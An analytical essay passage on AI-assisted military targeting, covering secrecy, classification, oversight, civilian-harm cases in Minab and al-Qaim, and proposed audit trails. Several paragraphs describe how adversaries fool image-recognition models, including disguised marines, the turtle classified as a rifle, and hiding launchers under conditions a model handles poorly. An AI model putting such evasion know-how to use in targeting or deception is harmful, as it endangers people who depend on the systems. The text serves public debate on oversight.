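Supporters of military AI reply that targeting was never transparent or reliable when people did it alone. In August 2021, as American forces left Kabul, a US drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians. According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance to the project, writing that the victims would have lived if the military had received AI for its drone video sooner. Another argued that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed in 2011. Stanley, the Pentagon's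 AI chief, was more moderate. He said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that humans and machines both make mistakes when they work alone, and that he wanted a team in which people supply context and legal judgement.

The Kabul strike is good evidence that people make terrible mistakes, but weaker evidence that object recognition would have prevented this one. The operators had followed the car for hours, yet they misunderstood who the driver was and mistook containers of water for explosives. A model might have recognised the containers or noticed children nearby, but it could also have produced a confident label that supported the operators' mistaken theory.

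People are also poor at explaining their own judgements. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had affected them. An experienced analyst who says that a vehicle "looks wrong" may be just as unable to identify what caused her judgement.

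Software is easier to test than a person because engineers can change one detail of an image and run the model again. But a commander can ask an analyst new questions and learn from her hesitation. Another analyst may also make different mistakes, whereas a model shared by every headquarters would repeat the same mistake at each one.

To determine whether AI makes targeting safer, the military would have to compare people who use the software with people who don't, giving both groups the same cases and the same amount of time. It would also have to count civilian deaths across the whole campaign, since many more strikes could raise the total even if the rate per strike fell.

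### Operators as handlers

Operators might learn when to rely on a system even if nobody can fully explain it. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood compares such systems to working dogs. A handler cannot say how a dog detects explosives, but through long practice she may learn what it does well and when it becomes unreliable. Wood proposes that people who use opaque AI in war should see themselves as handlers. He argues that this would also make clear that they are responsible for what happens when they use it.

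Handlers would need to know more than whether the system usually works. Wood distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A model might reliably guide weapons into enemy vehicles without factoring in the civilians beside them. He adds that the right amount of trust depends on the mission, so a drone that suits an army fighting another army could be unsuitable for peacekeepers.

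Wood and Rebera argue that no designer can write down every reason for holding fire. A system may correctly identify an enemy fighter but miss a fact that would make a decent soldier spare him. They also describe judgement as a finite resource. A force that accepted this would limit how many recommendations one person reviews in a shift, even if the system could produce more.

The comparison with dogs has weaknesses. A dog behaves much the same from month to month, but an update can change a model's behavior overnight and make the operator's experience out of date. A dog handler also soon learns whether a suitcase held a bomb, while someone who approves a strike may never learn whether the vehicle was a launcher. Without that feedback, she may become more confident in her intuition without becoming more accurate. It would also be unfair to hold her responsible for a fault the supplier concealed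 or a pace her commander imposed.

Training could address some of this. Operators could practise on cases with known answers, including many of the model's worst failures, and requalify after each major update. They could also be tested on the job, as airport screeners are when software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags. A targeting staff could similarly plant false detections among the real ones and remove the planted ones before anyone could act on them. The commander would then know what share of errors the reviewers were catching, and could slow the strikes when that share fell.

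## How classification limits who can take part

Classification legally restricts information to people cleared to see it. In a military AI programme, it can cover the test results, known faults and reports of failures that anyone would need to judge whether the force should use the model. An analyst may therefore have good evidence against a model, and a supervisor who wants to hear it, but be unable to show that evidence to the officer at the next desk.

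### How information becomes classified

President Obama set the main American rules for classifying information in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written authority can classify information for the first time. They must be able to identify or describe how its disclosure could damage national security, and the information must belong to one of eight categories. These include military plans, weapons systems and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems related to national security, a description that closely fits an AI model's error rate. The three levels depend on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

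Most people who mark documents as classified are applying a decision that someone else has already made. If an authorised official lists the launcher model's error rate as Secret in a classification guide, anyone who later writes down the rate must mark it Secret, without reassessing the harm that disclosure would do. In *Democratic Secrecy* (2004), the political theorist Dennis Thompson reported that the US government created more than 3.5 million new secrets a year, and that about three million officials and contractors could classify documents, many of them only because they were quoting a classified one. Those figures are more than 20 years old, but the Pentagon's volume of classified material is still growing, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

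Officials can also classify a list of unclassified items if the items together reveal something new. The analyst's 20 drone pictures might each be unclassified, but a list of the four that the model got wrong would show an enemy what the model confuses with a launcher.

The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. It also tells them not to classify when there is significant doubt about the need. But a system's high error rate can be both embarrassing and useful to an enemy, and an official who wants to hide it for both reasons could truthfully cite only the second. The rule about doubt gives no one a right they can enforce in court. Officials are also unlikely to suffer for classifying too much, but may lose their careers for releasing something harmful.

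### Clearance, need to know and special access

To see classified information, a person generally needs a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the order. The eligibility decision, usually called a clearance, follows a background investigation into matters such as debts, foreign contacts and criminal record. About 4.2 million people held a clearance in 2019. Under the need-to-know rule, people with a clearance may see only the secrets their own task requires. This rule excludes far more people from any particular secret than the clearance requirement does.

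The rule limits the damage a spy can do, but it also keeps colleagues from combining what they know. Suppose five targeting cells each check 20 detections and each find three errors. If the true error rate were 5 per cent, a cell would find three or more about 8 per cent of the time, so each could dismiss its result as chance. Together, though, the cells have found 15 errors in 100 detections, and at the same error rate the chance of finding that many or more is less than 1 in 7,000. Somebody has to see all five results to know that the model has a problem, but the cells may have no need to know about one another's targets.

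A special access programme adds controls when a department's leaders decide that the ordinary ones are not enough to protect a particular secret. However high their clearance, people may take part only if they are on an access list. Some of these programmes are unacknowledged, so members may not admit that the programmes exist. If the launcher model belonged to one, the analyst could not ask a friend in another command whether it also mistook tankers there, because asking would reveal a secret.

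Access also depends on nationality. American officials can mark a document as closed to foreigners, so a British officer working in the same headquarters may receive the model's detections but not its test results.

Officials can also exclude a critic by withdrawing her clearance, which often ends her job. In 1988, the Supreme Court held in a case about a Navy shipyard worker that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for a denial. Congress has since forbidden agencies to use clearance decisions to punish whistleblowers, but the employee still has to show that retaliation was the motive.

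### What may be secret about one model

The table applies the order's categories to the invented launcher model. Real classification decisions would vary by programme.

| Information | Why officials might classify it | Who might be unable to discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The pictures show which enemy vehicles American sensors have seen, and how clearly | University researchers, allied officers, uncleared engineers |
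| Error rates | They describe a system's capabilities | Reporters, voters, staff in other commands |
| Known weaknesses | An enemy could hide launchers where the model fails | Operators who receive detections but have no access to the test reports |
| Rules of use | An enemy could keep its vehicles below the confidence score that triggers a review | The public, and units working under different rules |
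| Incident reports | They reveal the sensor, the place and the unit | Supplier's engineers, analysts elsewhere, relatives of the victims |

Secrecy can separate people whose knowledge is useful only when combined. An engineer at the supplier may know that the training set contained few tankers, while an analyst knows that the model mislabels them. If the engineer cannot read the incident reports and the analyst cannot see the training data, neither can explain the fault.

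The analyst can challenge a marking she thinks is wrong. Under the order, authorised holders of information are "encouraged and expected" to do so, and agencies must protect them from retribution, offer an impartial review and tell them of their right to appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Only people who already have the information can use this process, and it settles only whether the marking is right, not whether the force should rely on the model.

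A secret also restricts debate more when outsiders don't know it exists. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls a secret shallow when the public knows that officials are withholding a particular item, and deep when a small group of officials hides even the secret's existence. The error rate of a publicly known system such as Maven is a shallow secret, so a senator or reporter can at least ask for it and draw some conclusion from a refusal. If the military were using an unacknowledged model to choose targets, nobody outside would know to ask about it.

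### The supplier's trade secrets

The law also protects companies' trade secrets. American defence contracts often give the government only limited rights to software that a company developed with its own money, so an office may be allowed to run a model but not to give it to an outside tester. A federal employee who reveals trade secrets without legal authority can be prosecuted even if the information is not classified.

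Ashley Deeks discusses this second kind of secrecy in *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. She notes that the US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors and that the public generally does not know what their contracts contain. Government lawyers may also struggle to find out what data a contractor used to train its AI.

Trade secrecy can last longer than classification. Officials normally have to set a date or event for declassifying information, often within ten years and generally within 25, although exemptions can extend this. A trade secret lasts as long as the company keeps it secret. The classification order forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition, so they should not classify a supplier's document just to keep it from rivals. But the interests of government and suppliers are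 converging. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum called for closer partnerships with AI companies and directed agencies to guard the most advanced models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### Exemptions from civilian transparency rules

Laws that require openness about civilian AI mostly exempt military AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. A targeting model therefore does not have to be listed in the public database that the act creates for many high-risk civilian systems. If a police force later used the same model, the exemption would not cover that use. The maker of a general-purpose model sold in Europe must publish a summary of its training data,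 so the public may learn more about a chatbot than about a version adapted by an army.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence altogether. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. European governments have long treated defence as a national responsibility, which helps explain both exemptions. The law of war still applies to weapons that use AI, but it doesn't require an army to tell the public which models it uses.

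US civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI use under White House rules for systems outside national security. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required separate inventories of national security systems with a high impact on rights or safety. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) points out that the memorandum made no provision for publishing them. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump's 2026 directive updated governance and oversight policies for such systems. The 2024 requirements may therefore no longer hold.

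### Deeks's double black box

National security decisions were hard to examine even before AI. In Just Security, Deeks calls the institutions that make these decisions the first black box and the opaque AI model inside them the second. She argued that the combination weakens four things public law expects of a government: acting lawfully, acting effectively, answering for mistakes, and justifying its decisions.

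Legal compliance suffers because government lawyers, who do much of the checking when courts rarely hear a case, can no longer question whoever made a judgement. They may be unable to find out whether the government collected a model's training data lawfully, and they may have to decide whether a treaty that assumes human judgement allows software to supply it. Power also shifts to engineers, who embed values in a model when they decide what it should prioritise. Deeks adds that they do this by choosing the model's initial weights, but these are usually random, so the choice of goals and training data matters more.

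Secrecy makes decisions worse by reducing the number of people who can spot a bad one. Deeks's example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. She thinks Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such broad authority for war if more people had known the truth. With AI, only some of the people who have access will understand the technology. Many officials admitted to the staff of a national commission on AI that they did not understand its basic concepts. Officials have had much more practice with AI since the commission finished in 2021, but using a chatbot teaches them little about how a targeting model fails.

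Responsibility is harder to assign because outsiders often cannot tell whether the CIA or the Defense Department carried out a drone strike. If a model contributed to a mistaken strike, the people who labelled its data, trained it, tested it and sold it may also be partly responsible. Officials could already refuse to explain a decision because it was classified, and when a model is involved, they may also be unable to justify the decision because they don't know the explanation.

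Most of this is a prediction based on how institutions work. Deeks's clearest examples, including a case in which intelligence officials misunderstood a surveillance tool and misdescribed it to a court, did not involve modern AI. But they show that overseers can be misled about secret, complicated technology even when no one lies. Software could also help oversight, since a program can store a fuller record of a decision than a tired staff officer would, but only people with access could read that record.

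### Deeks's remedies and Patel's criticisms

Deeks's main proposal is a law for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the American rules for covert action. It would require reports to Congress and prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. In a March 2026 lecture, she suggested that the President should have to sign off on high-risk uses (Handrinos, 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*). She would also create a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent expert staff.

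Faiza Patel, who co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, thinks reporting would improve on current practice but doubts that the covert-action model fits. A president can approve and describe a covert operation because it is a distinct event, but a command system may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions, so Congress would have to define which decisions it wanted reported. She also asks whether legislators would need the training data, case studies or simulations, and whether they and their staff could evaluate this material.

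For the executive branch, Deeks proposes having several agencies review high-risk tools, involving lawyers earlier and possibly creating an independent expert board with access to secrets. Patel calls such a board essential. The existing Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board might serve as a model, but it would need a much larger mission and budget to do the job. Patel wrote while the administration was cutting oversight staff, and she wanted Congress to set minimum staffing levels.

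Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI, and cites the Pentagon's published directive on autonomous weapons as an example. Patel warns that such statements can be boilerplate. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate" or naming who decides. She would also like more specific disclosures. Congress already requires officials to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and the public has learned how some programmes work from the published versions, which are often redacted. Patel infers that the government could disclose more about AI than people assume. The precedent supports disclosing legal rules and general methods, but gives less support for disclosing technical faults that an enemy could exploit.

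They disagree most sharply about companies. Deeks thinks companies, like allies and state governments, are outsiders who can sometimes see what is kept secret and have some influence over the executive, but she concedes that companies may misrepresent their products or refuse to share data. Patel thinks companies are unlikely to restrain the agencies because the companies are promoting AI for national security and warning against regulation. The later contract dispute that kept Claude off the Pentagon's chatbot portal suggests that a supplier can resist the Pentagon, but also that the Pentagon can buy from the supplier's rivals.

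### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that an enemy who knows a model's weaknesses can exploit them. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre described a test in which a Pentagon research agency trained a system for several days to detect approaching marines. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. They could fool the system without its code because they had seen that it learned from people walking normally.

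Detailed knowledge of a model can make an attack on it more precise. Around the time of the early Maven trials, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used full access to an image-recognition model to design a plastic turtle that the model classified as a rifle from almost every angle. In a war, suppose a model finds 90 per cent of launchers in the open but only 30 per cent under wet netting. An enemy with 100 launchers in the open who learned this could cover them all and reduce the number found from 90 to 30. The enemy could then use the surviving launchers to kill people whom an accurate model would have helped to protect.

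Secrecy also protects the sources of a model's training data. Before Pearl Harbor, the United States could read Japanese diplomatic messages only while Japan did not know that its code was broken. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) uses this case to show that disclosure can cut off information that a government needs for later decisions. Publishing training images could similarly show an enemy which of its bases a satellite had photographed.

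Closed discussion can also improve internal deliberation. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, reviews research on constitutional assemblies, parliaments and European ministers suggesting that people speak more frankly and compromise more easily in private. German constitutional law protects the government's internal deliberations before a decision. A colonel might admit that a model is failing if he knows the admission will not appear in the next day's newspaper. This is a reason to keep his remarks private, but not necessarily the model's test results.

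Chinen, who teaches law at Seattle University, warns that the argument about sources and methods is often weaker than it sounds. An opponent may already know the general method or have no practical way to counter it, or the information may matter little to the decision. Anyone can read that image-recognition models do badly in conditions missing from their training data, and early accuracy figures for Maven in snow are public. An enemy can also learn by watching which vehicles get hit, and researchers have found that tricks designed to fool one model often fool others. Secrecy therefore delays exploitation more reliably than it prevents it, though a delay may be enough for a commander in a short war.

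### Citizens who decide what may be secret

Even necessary secrecy weakens democratic control, because voters cannot approve or punish what they do not know about. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska argues that necessity alone does not give a government the authority to limit democratic control in this way. If officials may set aside the usual rules whenever a threat is serious enough, they can argue that each new threat justifies a lower threshold. In her view, even if the community later has no reason to regret a secret, that does not mean it authorised the secret beforehand.

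Thompson's dilemma is that citizens cannot evaluate some policies in public without defeating them. He therefore proposed that citizens openly decide beforehand which kinds of secret officials may keep, without needing to see every secret. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* gives his two conditions as necessity and "second order publicity about first order secrecy". He and the philosopher Amy Gutmann added that the details of a policy may be secret but the policy itself may not. They also required that the public know details are missing, and that citizens be able to debate the policy in advance and review the details afterwards.

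Legislators could debate whether the armed forces may use AI targeting models whose weaknesses remain secret, what tests the models must pass first, and when the results must be made public. They could do this without learning the specific weaknesses, such as the current model's difficulty with wet netting.

In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), Rahul Sagar, a political theorist then at Harvard, doubted that such rules would restrain a government that wanted to evade them. He pointed out that somebody must judge how much harm a disclosure would do, and only the executive has the information to judge it. He compared asking officials to make this judgment to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Explaining why something is secret can itself be harmful, so officials can decline to explain, or give reasons too general to test. Some secrets lose their value if officials even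 confirm that they exist.

Sagar thought the alternatives moved the problem elsewhere. If judges or legislators review secrets in closed sessions, citizens have to trust people whose work they cannot see. Review years later depends on officials agreeing to declassify the evidence. Leaks escape official control, but they rely on unelected people who may misjudge the harm. Manosevitz, in a sympathetic review of Sagar's later book *Secrets and Leaks* for the CIA's journal, wrote that most ideas for better regulation would worsen oversight or add another layer to it.

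Sagar supported his doubts with the example of the American intelligence agencies' secret budget. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, had told Congress that if officials published a single figure, "you will immediately get a debate as to what it includes", and that this debate would soon expose the agencies' activities. Courts repeatedly accepted the government's refusal to disclose the figure. But in 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, Congress required publication of the total for the national intelligence programme, and the government has continued to publish it without a breakdown. Colby's prediction was too pessimistic, and perhaps Sagar's conclusion was too. The outcome supports Thompson's idea that a public rule can separate a total from its details, although disclosure of the total took decades of pressure.

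### Whether to publish a targeting model's error rate

Some error rates are more dangerous to publish than others. Citizens can learn something about the risk to civilians from the share of detections that are wrong. If the share of launchers that the model misses were published, broken down by weather, terrain and camouflage, an enemy could use it to decide where to hide its own. A force could publish an overall figure for wrong detections and keep the figures for missed launchers secret.

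Even an overall figure could help an enemy if the force published it quickly. Suppose the enemy put out decoys and, a month later, wrong detections had risen from 5 to 20 per cent. The new figure would suggest that the decoys were working. A yearly figure, released late and rounded to the nearest five percentage points, would help the enemy much less. The force should also avoid naming the objects that the model confuses. If the enemy learned that analysts had begun to dismiss detections that looked like water tankers, it could disguise its launchers as tankers.

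Missile defence offers a partial precedent. For years the Pentagon published the results of intercept tests for the US defence system against long-range missiles, including failures in about two tests out of five. Congress and outside experts could debate whether the system was worth the money without knowing exactly which decoys would fool it. But those tests were rare, expensive and hard to hide, whereas a military can test a targeting model thousands of times without outsiders noticing.

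Under Thompson's approach, a law could require officials to publish the delayed, rounded figure. It could let them keep the breakdown secret until the model's successors no longer shared its weaknesses, and then order its release. Citizens would know what officials were withholding and could object to the arrangement. They could also debate whether any force should strike on the basis of a model that is wrong one time in five.

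Sagar's doubts apply to how officials would produce the number. Suppose a test set contains 900 detections in desert, of which 2 per cent are wrong, and 100 in snow, of which 40 per cent are wrong. The overall error rate is 5.8 per cent. If the programme office leaves out the snow, the rate falls to 2 per cent although the model is no better, and an outsider could not tell. Officials might also claim a security exemption in any year when the figure was bad. The law could reduce both problems by requiring testers outside the programme to choose the sample and a named official to sign each exemption publicly. Citizens would still have to trust those testers, but on a much narrower question than whether the whole programme was sound.

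The case for publishing an overall error rate, rounded and released after a delay, therefore seems stronger than the case for hiding it. The detailed breakdown should stay secret for as long as an enemy could use it, but that does not justify hiding it from cleared people in the same force who act on the model's output. A classification guide could state that everyone who reviews, approves or carries out a strike based on a model needs to know how often the model is wrong in their area and which objects it confuses.

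## Reconstructing an AI-assisted strike afterwards

When a strike kills the wrong people, an investigator has to explain a single decision, often months later. To reconstruct what happened, she needs an audit trail, which is a stored record of inputs, model version, outputs and human actions. An error rate is not enough because it describes thousands of detections.

### What an investigator needs

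Suppose a commander approved a strike on a water tanker that a model had marked as a launcher. The investigator needs the data as they stood at that moment. A display like Maven's merges many feeds, and each refresh may overwrite the one before. Merging can also hide how old a fact is. If the software stamps every object with the time of the latest refresh, a label that an analyst typed in 2013 will look as recent as an image from this morning. The record therefore has to include the date and source feed of each observation.

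She also needs the model version that marked the tanker. If engineers have since replaced it, the new version may label the same picture correctly, and she could wrongly conclude that the software was never at fault. Several models may also have contributed to one strike. Claude ran inside Maven during the Iran campaign, and according to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. She could not tell which model to examine from a note that "AI supported target selection."

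An engineer who has the original picture and the version of the image model used at the time can recalculate the model's score almost exactly. A language model is harder to replay because its output is usually partly random, so the same question can produce a different answer. The investigator therefore needs the original question and answer, and staff can easily lose both. An officer might ask a chatbot which of 50 naval facilities matter most, paste the answer into a briefing slide and close the chat window. Later readers of the slide would not know that his question had already described all 50 sites as naval facilities.

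The operator may not have seen everything the model produced. The score might have been 0.62, barely above the threshold, while her screen showed only a yellow box. A warning might have been behind a tab she never opened. Saved images of her screen would show what was displayed. The times she opened and closed the file would show the longest she could have spent on it, but not how closely she looked. The records will probably include the approving officer's name, but may not include the telephone call in which he asked whether anyone had doubts.

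A complete record of a strike helps only the people who are allowed to see it. If one of the feeds belongs to a special access programme, an investigator with a security clearance may receive the file without that feed. Outside reviewers and relatives of the dead may receive only the conclusion, or nothing.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

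Outsiders established much about the strike without American records. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible. The next day Bellingcat, which investigates using public material, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. ProPublica noted that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. WYSU (2026) reported that a preliminary American assessment also put the United States at fault, and that the military opened a formal investigation.

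Satellite images showed that the building had changed at least nine years before the strike. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

Reporters have had to rely largely on unnamed sources to explain why the military still treated the site as a naval facility. An analyst flagged changes there in 2019, but the note went unseen because military systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for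 "expediency".

The ignored warnings are more damaging to the commanders than the lost note, because the warnings gave somebody a chance to stop the strike. But a warning that intelligence is old does not reveal that the building is a school. To judge how serious the failure was, an investigator would need to know how many other targets carried the same warning and how many of those the staff rechecked. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, planners had reportedly added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the preceding weeks. If most targets carried the warning, people may have stopped noticing it.

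No official finding confirms that AI contributed to the strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior officials said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign, but they were not referring specifically to the school. In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error rather than AI. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven's recommendations for the first day had included the site, and that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the internal review, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

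Both accounts could be true. If Maven ranked sites from a database that still listed the school as a Guard facility, it could have worked as designed and still recommended the school. People would have made the original mistake, and the software would have moved it into a strike plan within minutes, leaving less time for anyone to notice. An investigator with the stored file could correct the label, run the ranking again and see whether the site dropped off the list. She could also check whether a model had examined a recent image and missed the playground. The military would fix an outdated label by connecting its databases, and an image error by retraining or replacing the model.

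The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. According to Egypt Independent, an official blamed the delay that followed on the need to examine failures going back years and involving several layers. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Members of Congress have demanded the findings, but by 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

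A military can publish an account of a mistaken strike within months while keeping some details secret. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Within seven months US Central Command published a redacted report of about 3,000 pages that described human errors and equipment failures.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 civilians, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Central Command denies responsibility for Lamerd, and a State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible.

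Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission's investigators concluded American forces had acted recklessly. The investigators worked from satellite images, video and dozens of interviews. Iran did not give them unhindered access and answered only about a quarter of their requests. This evidence can show that the school was recognisable from outside. It is weaker evidence of recklessness, which depends partly on who saw the warnings about old intelligence, and the best evidence of that would be in the American file.

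### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in al-Qaim, Iraq, on the night of 2 February 2024, when an American missile hit a parked car a few metres from him. US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, in response to a drone attack that killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military eventually accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally.

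Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, put these two admissions together. It described al-Rawi as apparently the first civilian the US military had officially acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. The military never accepted the claim of harm from the 2019 strike on farm labourers in Syria, and Maven's role in that strike became public only in 2026.

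When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer makes the first much less reassuring, because finding no indication of AI use means little if nobody recorded when AI was used.

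Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026) that the reply implied the military was not keeping a record of its targeting assessments. Her inference is reasonable, but a record may exist on a network that the spokesperson's office cannot search. Central Command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of harm to people nearby. If so, the procedure allowed a strike that killed a bystander, and the military has not publicly explained how.

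The case has other gaps. The military first admitted two deaths without saying whether they had occurred in Iraq or Syria. One source listed al-Rawi among a militia brigade's dead, according to an earlier Airwars file, but most sources said he belonged to no armed group. The two-line condolence letter names him, which largely settles whom the military meant, but does not mention how he died. His brother said the family had received no compensation from the United States.

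The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label would help an investigator if it stayed attached when an analyst copied the finding into a target file. The investigator would still need the model version and the score, especially once most products carried the label.

### How the US military assesses civilian harm

A claim of civilian harm can come from a relative, an aid group, a reporter or the unit that carried out the strike. Military staff assess the claim by checking whether American forces hit that place at that time, comparing the claim with video and intelligence, and deciding whether it is "more likely than not" that civilians were harmed. The military may then offer condolences or a payment. The assessment mainly establishes whether harm occurred, though a commander can order a separate investigation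 into the cause. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of these assessments and reports that they have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

The process is also slow compared with the pace of software updates. In al-Rawi's case, the first published admission came almost 11 months after the strike. If engineers had updated the model monthly, the relevant version would have been about ten updates out of date by then.

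The Pentagon began expanding the system in 2022, after the mistaken Kabul strike and press investigations into earlier deaths. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to place civilian-harm specialists in military commands and create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Congress then wrote the centre into law. The specialists' work included advising before strikes, for example by identifying schools and hospitals near a target. In 2025, under Hegseth, officials moved to close the centre and the policy office behind the plan. Just Security reports that the administration has significantly cut resources for assessments and reviews.

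EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, partly because of staff cuts. They might have missed the school too if they had relied on the same database, but looking for civilian buildings was one of their main tasks. A defender of the cuts could argue that these specialists duplicate the work of commanders and military lawyers, who already have a legal duty to verify targets, but that argument is weaker when a staff is approving hundreds of targets a day.

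Cuts also lengthen investigations after a war. If one in 100 of the 13,000 targets in Iran led to a serious claim and each claim took one person two weeks, ten assessors would need six months and two would need two and a half years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a faster campaign can create so many claims that evidence is lost before assessors can review it.

### Command responsibility after a strike

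Under the law of war, a commander is responsible for the unlawful orders he gives and for any crimes by his subordinates that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. AI does not change this, so a government can often name a responsible officer within hours of a strike, though it may still have no idea what went wrong.

A commander who approved a strike like the one in Minab might say he never saw a warning that the intelligence was old. If the record shows that he opened the warning and overrode it, he may have been reckless. If a staff officer cleared it before the file reached him, an investigator would have to ask who had allowed staff to do that. If the display failed to load it, he may have made an honest and reasonable mistake, and the same defect could mislead another commander the next day. Without the record, the military could punish a commander who was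 never shown the warning or excuse one who overrode it.

Punishment can also end an inquiry too early. Dismissing the commander would satisfy a demand for accountability but leave the analyst's note in a database that the targeting staff cannot see. The US Air Force handles this problem by running two investigations after serious crashes. A safety board looks for the cause and promises witnesses that the service will not use their statements to punish them. A separate board collects evidence for legal purposes and writes a report for public release.

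The same arrangement could work for AI-assisted strikes. An operator who accepted 200 recommendations in a shift without checking them would be more likely to admit it to a safety board than to a prosecutor. Prosecutors would still need full access to the logs, because confidentiality promised to a witness should not hide evidence of a crime. Relatives might reasonably resent a safety report they could never read, so the military would have to publish at least the cause and the remedy.

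### A minimum audit trail

Several senators have proposed record-keeping requirements for military AI. The table lists a minimum set of records that would cover both image models and chatbots, and the question about Minab that each record could help answer.

| Item | What to store | What it could settle about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A frozen copy of the target file, with the source and observation date of each entry | Whether the file contained the 2019 note |
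| Software | The version and settings of every model involved, with a copy that engineers can still run | Whether a model classified or ranked the site |
| Output | The exact question, answer, score and rank | Whether Maven recommended the school, and how highly |
| Display | Images of the screen, including warnings that users dismissed | Who saw the warnings about old intelligence |
| Review | Opening and closing times, sources consulted, changes and objections | Whether anyone looked at recent imagery |
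| Approval | The approver's name, the time and a short reason | Who accepted the risk, and why |

The system should create most of this record automatically, since a tired officer may forget to save a chat. It should also keep the recommendations that people rejected. An investigator who sees only the approved strikes cannot tell whether reviewers rejected one target in five or none.

A retention period of a few months would be too short, because reporters questioned Central Command about AI two years after al-Rawi died, and Shabibi examined the 2019 strike in Syria seven years after it happened. Ten years would cover both cases. When the military confirms that it has harmed civilians, it should also give their families a short unclassified account of whether AI helped select the target, what failed and what has changed since.

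### The costs of keeping records

Storage is the smallest difficulty. A target file with 20 images of 5 megabytes each, a two-minute compressed video of 75 megabytes, and 25 megabytes of text, screen images and logs would take up 200 megabytes. Files of this size for all 13,000 targets in Iran would take up 2.6 terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping nine rejected recommendations for every strike would raise the total to 26 terabytes. Full-length video from every drone would take far more space, but an investigator rarely needs all of it.

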